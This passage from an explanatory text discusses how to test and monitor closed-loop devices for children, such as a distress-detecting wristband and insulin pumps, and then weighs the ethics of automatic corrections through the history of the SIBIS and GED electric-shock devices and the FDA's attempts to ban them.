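Training on all the terms together slows this swing but doesn't prevent it. After two terms the combined rate is 45%, and it doesn't return to 60% until the end of the fifth term. The pupil would spend a school year without a prompt that worked, and have 150 episodes that the band could have prevented.

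A harmful prompt produces the opposite error. Suppose the model wrongly gives high scores to a pattern that, on its own, leads to distress only 10 times in 100, but the vibration frightens the pupil and distress follows 65 times in 100. The retrained model then predicts a 0.65 probability of distress, the band keeps vibrating, and its alarms look more accurate than before.

Developers can avoid both errors by logging every vibration and estimating the risk that follows each pattern with and without one. A micro-randomised trial would keep supplying examples of patterns with and without a vibration.

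Recordings made before a device existed have a milder form of the same problem, because adults were already stepping in. If a teacher usually calms a pupil who starts pacing, a model may learn that pacing is harmless. The data used to design the toothbrushing program Oralytics had a different gap. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) reports that the program's algorithm was designed using an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days. Nobody in that study received a prompt, so the data showed how people brushed but not how they would respond to reminders.

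### What happened to trained networks in a loop

Two simulation studies from 2026 show how badly a model can perform in use after doing well on recorded data. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) trained a small neural network to help control a simulated joint, like one in a powered exoskeleton. A simple controller kept the joint stable during data collection and kept running alongside the network afterwards. The network fitted the recorded data almost perfectly, but when Lippi stopped it learning and let it act, the joint went out of control in 64 of 100 runs.

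In the other 36 runs, the frozen network followed the target movement better than the simple controller alone, with an average squared error of 0.12 compared with 0.20. A developer who happened to see one of those runs would have been encouraged. A network that kept learning in small, limited steps had an error of only 0.004, but one that learned too fast had an error of 19.3.

Lippi attributes the failure to the network's own actions, which pushed the joint into states that were missing from the training data. But the test also involved much larger movements than the training, so the network might have failed anyway. A wristband trained in quiet lessons and then used on sports day would have both problems. Continuous learning may also be a poor remedy for a wristband. The simulated joint had a target position at every step, so the network could measure its error, whereas a wristband can't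 distinguish a prevented episode from a false alarm.

The other study, *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026), used simulated robot arms that learned to pick things up by copying human demonstrations. In a task where the object was a can, Malili added random errors to the can's recorded position, a common way to make a robot less sensitive to faulty vision. The programs controlling the arms learned to rely less on the can's recorded position and more on the arm's position. This worked on the recordings because a person who could see the can had steered the arm towards it, so the arm's position indicated where the can was.

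Once a program was steering the arm, the arm's position reflected only the program's own guesses. Among programs of one type, the one trained with the largest errors reacted about 9% as strongly to the position reading as the one trained without errors. It therefore looked the most robust on recorded data. When it steered the arm, it picked up the can in 22% of attempts, even with perfect readings, while the program trained without errors always succeeded.

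Malili noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, but then used it to predict success rates at two new error levels. The predictions were 76% and 40%, and the actual rates were 76% and 38%. The amount of error in training predicted success equally well, so the experiment doesn't establish that ignoring the reading caused the failures. It does show that a model can score well on recordings and still perform poorly in use. A distress model could make a similar mistake if it learned to rely on signs that a teacher was already helping, such as a pupil who stops pacing when an adult walks over.

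### Stages of testing

| Stage | Who is exposed to mistakes | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | Unstable control and responses to rare events | Harms that the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware with injected faults | Nobody | Whether limits, alarms and fallbacks work | How a child reacts |
| Silent trial | Children wear the sensor, but nothing acts on them | Error rates in daily life | Whether the action helps |
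| Supervised use | A few children, with an adult beside them | Whether children tolerate the action and adults can stop it | Whether children do better than without it |
| Randomised trial | Many children | The average effect of the action | Rare harms, or the effect on one particular child |

### Simulated patients

The best-known simulated patients are those in the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. It has 300 virtual patients, 100 of them children, and simulates the errors of glucose sensors and insulin pumps. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of glucose monitoring and control, reports that simulating 24 hours takes less than two seconds. At that speed, a 13-week trial in 100 virtual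 children would take about five hours.

Developers can use a simulator to test events too rare or dangerous to try on a real child. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures and unreported meals. A simulator can also reveal faults that ordinary software tests miss. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that testing each function, and the connections between them, cannot show how the whole algorithm will interact with a patient's body.

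The number of virtual patients matters too. The simulator version described there has only ten virtual children, aged 2 to 12. If an algorithm were unsafe for one child in 20, a random group of ten would include no such child about 60% of the time.

A simulator also contains only what its builders put in. In the 2008 and 2013 versions, the body's sensitivity to insulin did not change during the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Until the 2017 version corrected this, an algorithm that controlled glucose badly in the early morning could have passed. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, although simulation can rule out poor designs.

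The FDA expects the patient model used to evaluate a device to generally differ from the one used to design it, and recommends checking the evaluation model against data not used to build it. Otherwise the developer is partly testing the algorithm against the assumptions it was designed on. Singh and colleagues' glucose controller, for example, worked perfectly on the simple model it was designed for but not on a more realistic one.

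A wristband developer has no validated simulator of a distressed pupil, but could simulate one pupil who is calmed by vibration, one who ignores it and one who is frightened by it. The band's limits should keep all three safe, since nobody knows in advance which kind of pupil will wear it. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar approach for health apps. It builds a simulation from earlier data and varies the size of the treatment's effect, the differences between people and the amount of missing data.

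### Breaking the device on purpose

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real device to a simulated patient. For example, an insulin pump delivers insulin into a measuring instrument, a computer calculates how the simulated child's glucose would change, and the pump receives an artificial sensor signal in return. This can reveal problems that a purely virtual test would miss, such as a slow motor or a weak battery. The FDA recommends measuring the delays and errors that the test equipment itself adds, because they can make the device look better or worse than it is.

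Engineers also test systems by deliberately creating faults, a method called fault injection. The FDA's examples include noisy or missing sensor data and a failed actuator, the part that delivers the treatment. Engineers could test an insulin pump with a sensor that reads half the true glucose level, to see how long the pump withholds insulin and whether anyone gets a useful warning. The table lists some suggested tests for a wristband.

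| Injected fault | What the band should do |
|---|---|
| The pulse signal freezes at its last value | Recognise the fault, stop vibrating and tell the teacher |
| The software sends the same command twice | Vibrate once |
| The motor sticks on | Cut its power through a separate circuit |
| The school's wireless network fails | Keep to its limits, while the teacher's receiver shows the lost link |
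| The clock jumps by an hour | Pause until someone confirms the permitted hours |
| Two pupils swap bands | Refuse to start without confirmation of who is wearing it |

Faults should be tested in combination as well as one at a time. In the Tandem recall, an app that kept crashing also drained the pump's battery. Ten possible faults make 45 pairs. An automated test rig could run these overnight, but someone would still have to decide what the device should do in each case.

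### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data, but its outputs trigger nothing and staff can't see them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Researchers tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on held-back images from the original data.

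In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys, the model's AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, it classed every kidney as obstructed. If clinicians had relied on the model, healthy infants might have had unnecessary tests or even operations.

The researchers suspected that the patients had changed. The new infants were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and the balance of left and right kidneys was different. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images had been saved as JPEGs and the new ones as PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85.

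Because the researchers had found the repair using the first silent trial's data, they retrained the model and ran a second trial with 711 kidneys. This time the AUC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. The episode shows why the first plausible explanation for a failure should be tested before it is accepted. Correcting for age barely helped, even though a change in patients' ages sounds like a likelier reason for a medical model to fail than a change in file format.

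Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, silently tested a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how the hospital stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians. The researchers grouped the results by month, which was sensible because a single six-month average could hide a gradual decline.

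For a wristband, a silent trial would give the first realistic count of needless vibrations. An observer would have to log real episodes without seeing the band's output, because its alarms could influence what the observer counts as distress. At two episodes a day, four school weeks would produce about 40 episodes. If the band detected 36 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a plausible range of about 77% to 96%. The estimated rate of needless vibrations would be more precise, because the same four weeks would contain more than 7,000 calm readings.

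A silent trial is harder to justify if the model might detect an emergency. Researchers testing a suicide detector cannot ethically wait a month to read its alerts. They could run it alongside the school's existing safeguards and have a clinician read each serious alert the same day. The trial would not be completely silent, and the clinician's responses would change some outcomes, but that is better than ignoring a child in danger.

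### Supervised use

No one can learn whether children tolerate the system until it starts acting. The first few pupils should each have an adult beside them who can stop the band immediately, watch for refusal and note what happens after each vibration. Insulin researchers similarly tested closed-loop systems under controlled conditions before sending them home with families.

That adult's presence makes the results look better than in ordinary use. A pupil may be calmer because someone is paying attention, and an observer with no other duties will stop a faulty band sooner than a teacher with 25 pupils. Testers should therefore reduce the supervision in steps and check again at each one.

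If a device's safety depends on someone intervening, the FDA wants user tests to show that this protection is adequate. Testers could make the band fail without warning during an ordinary lesson and time how long the teacher takes to notice. The agency accepts simulated settings for much of this testing but says that tests in real use may be necessary, because people's mistakes with automation can be hard to predict. It also suggests letting trainees experience failures during practice, including failed warnings. A teacher who has already seen the band miss an episode may be less likely to assume that a pupil is calm just because the band is still.

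A small pilot can also miss technical faults that appear only with more users. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* reports that the Oralytics team ran a pilot with ten people before the main trial, then added about five participants every two weeks. As numbers grew, the algorithm began requesting data more often than another part of the system allowed, and it received empty replies. Ten users had been too few to expose this fault. A school should likewise test whether the receivers and network can handle a full set of bands before pupils wear them.

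### Does the action help?

A randomised trial should measure what happens to the children, because a system can detect events well without helping them. The large oxygen trial in newborns shows that even a device that meets its own target can have little effect on health.

Researchers could randomly assign each pupil one of three versions of the wristband. The first would vibrate when the model predicts distress, the second would vibrate equally often but at random times, and the third would only record. If pupils did equally well with the first two, and better than with the third, the vibration would be helping but the prediction would add nothing. The school could then use a simple timer and avoid collecting children's pulse data.

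The main outcome could be the number and length of distress episodes, judged by observers who don't know which version the pupil has. Researchers should also count injuries, missed lessons and signs of refusal. A fall in visible episodes would be a poor result if pupils had only learned to freeze when the band buzzed.

Such a trial would need to be larger than most studies in this field. Suppose pupils average two episodes a day, with a standard deviation of about one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction, researchers would need about 63 pupils in each of three groups, or 189 in all. The Northeastern group's hospital study of wearable sensors had 70 participants. A trial in which each pupil tried every version in turn would need fewer pupils, but a pupil who learns the calming routine in the first period keeps that skill in the next, which makes the versions harder to compare.

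### What no serious events can rule out

A trial of this size could still miss serious harm. Suppose the true rate of a harmful event is *r* per child-year, where a child-year is one child using the system for one year. If the events are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* child-years is

e^(−*r* × *n*)

The chance of seeing no events falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3. The rule of three, which the audit of Ash applied to conversations, therefore also applies to observation time. If no event occurs, rates up to about 3/*n* remain plausible. One hundred children who use a system for 13 weeks provide 25 child-years. If none of them has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 3/25, or 12 per 100 child-years.

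| Use without a serious event | Child-years | Rate that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 children for 13 weeks | 25 | 12 per 100 child-years |
| 100 children for a year | 100 | 3 per 100 child-years |
| 1,000 children for a year | 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 child-years |
| 3,000 children for a year | 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 child-years |

If one event occurs in the 25 child-years, the limit rises to about 19 per 100. Researchers then also need to know how often such events happen without the device. A trial would need almost 800 child-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 3 to 6 events per 100 child-years.

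The rule assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate. A bad production batch or software update can affect thousands of devices at once, as Abbott's faulty glucose sensors did, and years of safe use before the change are weak evidence of the risk after it. Simulated child-years don't count towards *n*, because even a million of them can't reveal a harm that the simulator leaves out.

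### When to stop a trial

Researchers should decide before a trial what would make them stop it, because they may find excuses to continue once they have invested months of work. An independent data and safety monitoring board, which reviews a trial's results as they come in, can apply these stopping rules. One serious injury that the system may have caused should pause the trial until someone has investigated it.

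Common, milder harms need a numerical rule. Suppose the silent trial shows that a pupil's readings get worse after 30% of flagged moments with no vibration. The researchers could take the band off any pupil whose readings get worse after six or more of the first ten vibrations. If vibration has no effect on the pupil, they would still remove the band about 5% of the time. If vibration upsets the pupil so that readings get worse 70% of the time, they would remove it about 85% of the time. Readings taken close together aren't independent, so the real figures would be less favourable. Visible distress or refusal should end the session at once, whatever the count.

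Stopping a trial early because the device seems to work requires stronger evidence than the usual 5% standard. If researchers check for a benefit five times and apply that standard each time, the chance of declaring a useless device successful rises to about 14%.

### Live monitoring

Oralytics set upper and lower limits on the number of prompts. Staff checked the counts on a screen every day and were to contact the engineers if a count passed a limit. MiWaves, the cannabis program, automated the check and also counted prompts over seven days. The counts never reached these limits in either trial, but many other things went wrong.

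*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) sorts such problems by severity. The wristband column is a suggestion.

| Level | Meaning | Example from the trials | Wristband equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Affects people's experience or ruins the data | The computer runs short of memory | Vibrations outside the limits |
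| Yellow | Stops the algorithm learning or personalising | The algorithm loses its database | The model has no data, so the band stays still |
| Green | Needs recording for later analysis | Details of a crash and whom it affected | A new strap or software version |

Problems rated red or yellow triggered an automatic email. Oralytics lost its database connection three times, and each time the engineers restarted it without finding the cause. During these failures, the program chose prompts by a coin toss. A fallback like this can keep a trial running for months with an unexplained fault. That may be acceptable for toothbrushing reminders, but a device that acts on a child's body should be suspended if it has such a fault.

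MiWaves ran out of memory twice, and its algorithm crashed. The team added memory and a low-memory warning, which later went off once, in time to prevent another crash. Trella and colleagues give only a yellow rating to the mix-up in which one participant received another's treatment. With wristbands, the same error would make the wrong pupil's band vibrate, so it should be rated red, and the band should stop automatically, before anyone reads the alert email.

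Monitoring only the algorithm would have missed the blank schedules in Oralytics, because the algorithm was working correctly. A school should likewise monitor vibrations at the motor, because the model's log would look normal even if a command never reached it.

Ordinary events such as travel can cause faults. When a MiWaves participant travelled to another time zone and missed a self-report, the system could have the wrong time of day for that person from then on. The team corrected this within two business days. A wristband with the same fault could start vibrating at bedtime during a school trip abroad.

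### What the logs must keep

In one trial of HeartSteps, a program that encourages physical activity, recent step counts sometimes arrived too late for the algorithm, which used estimates instead. The system later overwrote the estimates with the real counts without saving a copy. Ghosh and colleagues explain that researchers couldn't reconstruct why the algorithm had made the decisions based on those estimates.

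On a wristband, this mistake could mislead investigators. Suppose the link drops at 10:14, the software fills in an assumed pulse of 85, and the band doesn't intervene. At 11:00 the true reading of 120 arrives and replaces the 85 in the log. Investigators would conclude that the model had failed to respond to a racing pulse, when the fault was a lost connection. The log should keep both numbers, with the times at which the band recorded and received them.

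A developer can also test whether the log is complete. After each update in Oralytics and MiWaves, researchers recalculated the model from the stored data and confirmed that it matched the one in use. If a school's supplier can't reproduce past decisions from its stored data, it can't reliably explain an incident.

### Testing again as the child and the software change

A wristband that passed its tests in September may no longer suit the pupil by the following spring. Their resting pulse may have fallen, and the calming routine may have become a habit that needs no prompt.

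A school could return the band to silent mode for two weeks each term, with the teacher watching as usual, and compare the band's predictions with what happens. This would give the developer new records unaffected by vibrations and show whether the pupil can manage without prompts. A change of medicine, class or school should trigger an extra check.

Software updates need their own tests, even when they look minor. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the maker of a commercial wearable may change how the device processes signals without telling the developers who rely on it. It would be unwise to assume such a change is harmless after the file-format failure at SickKids. A school's contract could require the supplier to give notice of every update and let the school delay it, except for urgent security repairs.

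Before installing an update, the supplier can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and list every reading at which they disagree. Twenty school days produce 7,200 readings per pupil. If the new version would make the band vibrate at 300 of them and the old one at 100, the supplier should find out why, even if average accuracy has improved. The supplier should separate the results by pupil, because a change that helps most pupils may make the band useless for one. Replaying recordings can't predict how a pupil will react to the extra vibrations, so a large change should repeat the silent trial and supervised use.

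US rules on learning systems are still fairly general. In its 2023 closed-loop guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to discuss the design and test plan for machine-learning algorithms with the agency, rather than setting tests itself. This flexibility makes sense because devices differ so much, but it leaves parents and schools without a public standard to compare a product against.

In December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks the changes could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring their performance after sale.

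If a wristband counted as a medical device, its plan might let the maker adjust a pupil's threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 after a successful replay and two silent weeks. The plan would not extend to a stronger vibration or use with younger children, because the original tests would not have covered either change.

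## When should a machine not correct a person, even if the correction works?

A machine can be wrong to intervene even if it detects a behaviour reliably and stops it every time. The behaviour may harm nobody, the correction may hurt more than it helps, or a gentler method may work just as well. The longest-running dispute of this kind is about using electric shocks to stop people from injuring themselves.

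That dispute is about whether a shock that stops blows to the head leaves the person better off despite the pain and fear it causes. The earlier formula for deciding when to act cannot settle it, because the formula sets how certain a detection must be before the machine acts, and a sensor can detect a blow to the head with near certainty.

### How SIBIS worked

Some people with severe disabilities hit their heads hard enough to risk blindness, brain haemorrhage or death. In 1970 Mooza Grant, whose autistic daughter injured herself, built a device that detected head-banging and gave a shock. The device stopped her daughter's head-banging at once and still worked many years later, according to NASA's *Self-Injury Inhibitor*. Grant later asked the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory for a more compact version. The result was SIBIS, the Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System,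 which went on sale by prescription after trials in 1987 and 1988.

Therapists had already tried giving shocks by hand. The behaviour stopped quickly but returned when the therapist left the room. Newman (1984), in *Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System*, argued that patients had come to associate the shock with the therapist and the place. An automatic device would respond to every blow, everywhere, without delay. It worked like this:

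1. A switch in a headband contained a steel ball and a magnet. If a blow accelerated the head by about 2 g (twice the acceleration due to gravity) or more, the ball rolled up a slope and closed a circuit.
2. The headband sent a coded signal through a magnetic field. Each patient had a different code, so one patient's blow could not set off another's shock.
3. A unit on the arm, or on the arm or leg in the version on sale, checked the code. If it matched, the unit gave a shock and sounded a buzzer.
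4. The headband counted its signals and the other unit counted its shocks. Equal counts showed that the system was working.

Newman reports that vigorous exercise, including tennis, did not reach 2 g, while injurious head-banging did. But the switch could not detect the cause of a blow, so a fall or a punch from another child might also have triggered a shock. It also reacted only after a blow, so it could not prevent the first one.

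To prevent abuse, the designers built a limit on shock length into the chip's hardware. The chip allowed a shock of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, or the buzzer alone, and nobody could program a longer shock. NASA gives a shock length of under 0.1 seconds for the commercial version. However, the limit applied to each shock separately, and Newman describes no limit on the number of shocks in an hour or a day.

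### The study of five people

*Clinical Evaluation of the Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System (SIBIS)* (Linscheid, Iwata and colleagues, 1990) describes the treatment of five people who had long hit their own heads or faces and whom nobody had managed to help. Sessions took place in various settings and lasted from ten minutes to all day. The self-injury stopped almost completely and at once. Follow-up of four of the five suggested that the benefit continued, with no harmful side effects.

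The researchers used two designs that can give good evidence from a few people. In a reversal design, they start the treatment, withdraw it and start it again. In a multiple-baseline design, they start it at different times for different people or settings, and check that each improvement comes only when treatment begins. The changes in self-injury were sudden and nearly complete, which is unlikely to be coincidence, so the study is good evidence that the shocks suppressed self-injury in these five people.

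The study is much weaker evidence of a cure. A reversal design is convincing only if the behaviour comes back when the treatment stops, so a clear result shows that the person still needs the device. The study had no comparison group, some of the follow-up was anecdotal, and one person had no follow-up. A therapist triggered some of the shocks, so the results do not all come from automatic operation. The researchers also call the stimulation "mild", whereas Newman describes a circuit designed to produce a painful shock. In a later talk, *Multiple considerations in the long-term treatment of self-injurious behavior*, Linscheid acknowledged that researchers had yet to study long-term use in detail.

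### A stronger device, triggered by staff

The current dispute is about a different device, the Graduated Electronic Decelerator (GED). The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential centre for disabled children and adults in Canton, Massachusetts, makes the GED and is the only US institution that still uses such devices. A member of staff watches the resident and decides when to give a shock, so the GED is not a closed loop.

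The table draws on Newman and on the FDA's *Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2024). The figure for the SIBIS current comes from a case study summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, a website on behaviour analysis. The figure for the length of a GED shock comes from the centre's director, Glenda Crookes, in a report by PureSource News.

| | SIBIS | GED |
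|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Headband sensor, or a therapist | Staff |
| Behaviour that brings a shock | Blows to the head or face | Self-injury and aggression, but also threats, disruption or trying to remove the device |
| Current | 3.5 milliamps | 15 milliamps, or 41 in the strongest model |
| Length of shock | At most 0.2 seconds | About 2 seconds |
| Position | Arm or leg | Up to five electrodes on the arms, legs, torso or feet |

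The strongest GED therefore delivers nearly 12 times the current for at least ten times as long. Current is only a rough guide to pain, which also varies with sweat, electrode position and how recently the person had a shock. Even so, the 1990 results are not evidence that the GED is safe.

Human control does not always make an automatic system safer. A person can withhold a shock that would be pointless, but may also be allowed to punish more kinds of behaviour. The automatic device SIBIS could give a shock only in response to a blow, whereas staff at the Rotenberg Center could use a remote trigger to shock a resident for anything on the resident's treatment plan, including disobedience.

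### The attempt to ban the shocks

In March 2020 the FDA banned shock devices for self-injury and aggression. It was the agency's third ban on a medical device, after prosthetic hair fibres and powdered gloves, according to RAPS's *Appeals court overturns FDA's ban of electric shock*. To ban a device, the agency has to find an "unreasonable and substantial risk" that better labelling cannot remove. It weighs the device's risks and benefits against those of other treatments, and does not have to prove that anyone has been injured.

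FDA's *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020) lists depression, post-traumatic stress, anxiety, panic, burns, tissue damage and learned helplessness among the risks of these devices. The agency accepted that a shock can interrupt self-injury in some people, but there had been no randomised trials and it found no good evidence of a lasting effect. It concluded that other treatments usually work even in severe cases, though not always completely. These treatments start by assessing what triggers the behaviour, then change the person's surroundings and teach other ways to get what they need, sometimes with medication as well.

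The FDA estimated that at least 25,000 people in the United States had extreme self-injury or aggression. In 2016, the Rotenberg Center used shocks on 51 people, about one for every 500 in that estimate. The centre said it took the hardest cases. The FDA replied that other institutions treated extreme cases without shocks, and that it had no evidence that the centre's residents were uniquely resistant to treatment.

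The centre and residents' families sued, and in July 2021 a federal appeals court overturned the ban by two votes to one. Sentelle (2021), writing for the majority, held that by banning a device for one purpose while allowing it for others, the FDA had interfered with the practice of medicine, which federal law forbids. For example, the FDA still allowed shock devices for quitting smoking. The court ruled on the agency's powers and did not find the shocks safe. It later refused to reconsider the decision (Disability Scoop, *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities*, 2021).

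Congress changed the law in 2022 to let the FDA ban a device for particular uses. The agency proposed the ban again in March 2024. It had found five new studies, but the centre's staff had written or co-written four of them, largely using data the FDA had already seen.

The government's regulatory agenda listed May 2026 as the date for a final rule, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices*. The FDA missed that date, as JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out* reports, and by 1 June it had published neither a rule nor a new date, according to Peterson (2026), who cites STAT News. The proposed ban takes effect only if the FDA finalises it. In a report on the missed date, a spokesperson for the centre said that 54 of its 347 residents received some form of shock treatment.

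### The case for the shocks and the case against

Supporters, including residents' parents, call the shocks a court-approved, medically sound last resort, according to ABC 17 News' *Federal appeals court vacates FDA rule banning electric shock devices*. The centre says its clients have exhausted other treatments. Crookes has acknowledged that a two-second shock is painful but says a resident's family and a judge must approve the device before staff use it.

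The families' argument is strongest when the realistic alternative is also harsh. Someone who would otherwise blind himself may spend his days in arm restraints, which Newman notes protect the body but prevent even basic education and social contact. A parent could reasonably prefer a few seconds of pain to years of that. Three former residents also opposed the 2020 ban. In 2018, a Massachusetts judge found that professionals had no consensus on whether the shocks met the accepted standard of care. The state's highest court upheld that finding in 2023, though the evidence dated from 2016 and earlier.

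Disabled people's organisations reject the idea that using electric shocks to change behaviour is a treatment. Comments supported by Disability Rights California state that shock "is not 'treatment'" and that there is no reliable evidence of long-term benefit. After the 2021 ruling, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, run by autistic people, urged the FDA to do "whatever it takes" to restore the ban. CHADD's *ASAN Letter Urging FDA to Release Final Rule* excerpts a letter in which the network and its co-signatories wrote that disabled people were still suffering "painful and dangerous electric shocks". Robyn Linscott of The Arc, a disability charity, calls the use of the devices abusive, and United Nations officials have called it a form of torture. If they are right, showing that the shocks work would not justify them, because many forms of abuse also change behaviour.

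### Five tests for a correction

Much of the dispute is about five questions that apply equally to milder devices. The table compares shocks, a wristband that vibrates to stop hand-flapping, and an insulin pump.

| Test | Shock for head-banging | Vibration for hand-flapping | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious is the harm it prevents? | At worst, blindness or death | Usually none | Ketoacidosis and death |
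| What does it impose? | Pain, fear and a device worn all day | Discomfort and the loss of a way to cope | A tube under the skin and a device worn all day |
| Is there a gentler option? | Usually | Leave the child alone | Injections, but nothing replaces insulin |
| Does the benefit last? | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, while treatment continues |
| Whose interest does it serve? | The person's, but also the staff's | Mostly other people's | The child's |

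Hand-flapping is harmless, so a wristband that stops it fails the severity test, and that is enough to rule it out however accurate it is. Head-banging is clearly severe enough to pass that test, so whether a device should use shocks to stop it depends on the other four tests.

The FDA and a task force of the Association for Behavior Analysis International, a professional body, disagree about the evidence on pain and psychological harm. The task force found no strong evidence of negative side effects. The FDA replies that none of the new studies had a plan for recording side effects, and that many of the people who received shocks could not easily report them. In one study, the centre's staff reviewed 173 patients' records but listed only the side effects they remembered as most common, and left out pain. The rule of three cannot be used here, because it applies only when somebody has looked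 for harmful events and found none. The rate of psychological harm is unknown, and those who want to use the device should be responsible for measuring it.

"Last resort" should mean that staff have properly tried the gentler options. The standard way to choose among those options is a functional analysis, in which staff vary the situation to find out what maintains a behaviour, but the task force reported that the centre rarely did one. When residents stop responding to the strongest shock, the centre sometimes uses a "holster program", which rewards them with music or videos for keeping their hands in a holster. The FDA takes this as evidence that a gentler method was available all along. The point is fair, but the programme also includes a shock if residents take their hands out, so it doesn't show that rewards alone would have worked.

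For the hardest cases, the evidence for gentler methods is also limited. *Molecular Pathways, Neural Circuits and Emerging Therapies for Self-Injurious Behaviour*, a 2025 review, reports that behavioural programmes are best practice but that severe self-injury still needs better treatments. *Application of the augmented competing stimulus assessment* (2025) describes a study of five hospital inpatients with a treatment-resistant type of self-injury. The study looked for items they could use to restrain themselves instead of hurting themselves. It was as small as the 1990 SIBIS study, but a failed trial of such an item does the person far less harm than a failed trial of shocks.

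The case for shocks is weakest on lasting benefit. Of the 173 patients in the review, the centre selected only 23 (13%) for planned removal of the device. According to the task force, the centre expects most clients to need shocks for 5 to 20 years. Some people get used to the shocks and receive stronger ones, and some stop responding even to those. The task force did find that shocks can suppress problem behaviour for up to five years, which matters to someone whose behaviour would otherwise blind them.

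One study co-written by the centre's staff compares indefinite use of the device to insulin for diabetes. A treatment can be worthwhile without being a cure, but a shock works by hurting the patient, whereas insulin replaces something the body lacks. The shock also leaves the cause of the self-injury untouched and may delay its diagnosis.

A correction can serve other people's interests without anyone intending it. Newman introduced SIBIS partly by pointing out that caring for people who injure themselves was expensive, labour-intensive and emotionally demanding. A device that solves these problems for staff may do little for the resident. A useful check is whether anybody would still want the correction if the person lived alone. They may well want it for head-banging, but almost certainly not for noncompliance.

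A machine should not use a correction that fails the other tests, however dangerous the behaviour is. The more dangerous the behaviour, the more important it is to find its cause and to use a response that keeps working. In an emergency, a carer may have to block a blow or hold someone's arm, but that doesn't justify years of automatic punishment.

### What a parent's consent can and cannot do

Parents can consent to medical treatment for a young child, and a guardian or court can do so for an adult who lacks the legal capacity to decide. Massachusetts courts ask what the person would choose if they could, an approach called substituted judgement. These procedures protect people from staff who act on their own authority. They also give parents, who usually know the child best, a say in the decision.

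Consent does not reduce the pain. To show this, the FDA compares the centre's residents with a smoker who uses a shock device to quit. The smoker can take the device off as soon as it hurts too much, but a resident cannot, and the person who signed the consent form does not feel the shock. This lack of control is itself a risk, because even a fairly weak shock can cause panic in someone who has had several and cannot prevent the next.

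Assent is the child's own agreement, which adults should seek in addition to a parent's consent. The FDA's rules for clinical research define it as affirmative agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. The rules allow exceptions, for instance when a child is too young to be asked or when a study offers an important benefit available nowhere else. The task force's evidence indicates that staff at the Rotenberg Center did not seek assent even from residents with mild or no intellectual disability.

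Supported decision-making goes further than asking for a yes or no. Others help the person understand the options and express a choice, instead of deciding for them. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to give disabled people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. It also gives disabled children the right to express their views, with suitable help, and to have adults take those views seriously in line with the child's age and maturity. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

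To support the ten-year-old pupil with the wristband, a teacher could let him hold it and feel its weakest vibration on his palm before anyone straps it to his wrist. The teacher could then offer him a choice of two pictures, one of the band and one of a card that he hands over when he wants a break, and repeat the offer on several days. If he usually picks the card, the school learns that he wants help but not the band.

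### Recognising a "no" without words

A person who doesn't speak can refuse a device by pulling at it, hiding from it, tensing, freezing, or crying when an adult brings it out. The FDA found several of these reactions in published accounts of shock devices. Because people differ, a parent or familiar carer should write down beforehand how the child shows dislike. Staff can then compare how the child reacts to the device and to something neutral, such as a hat. Someone who doesn't benefit from the device should make the final judgement.

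The task force found that residents could be shocked for trying to remove the GED. Such a rule hides dissent, because if a resident stops pulling at the electrodes, staff may conclude that he has accepted them when he has only learned that pulling hurts. Learned helplessness has a similar effect, because a person who has given up may look calm. No system should use a correction to discourage people from removing it, and sudden compliance after weeks of resistance should worry the adults in charge.

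Apparent agreement can mislead too. Newman wrote that patients who wore the forerunner of SIBIS felt so secure that they resisted when somebody took it away. They may have valued a device that stopped them hurting themselves. But the device also included a protective helmet, and they may have wanted only that. Offering them the helmet without the shock unit would have helped to show which they wanted.

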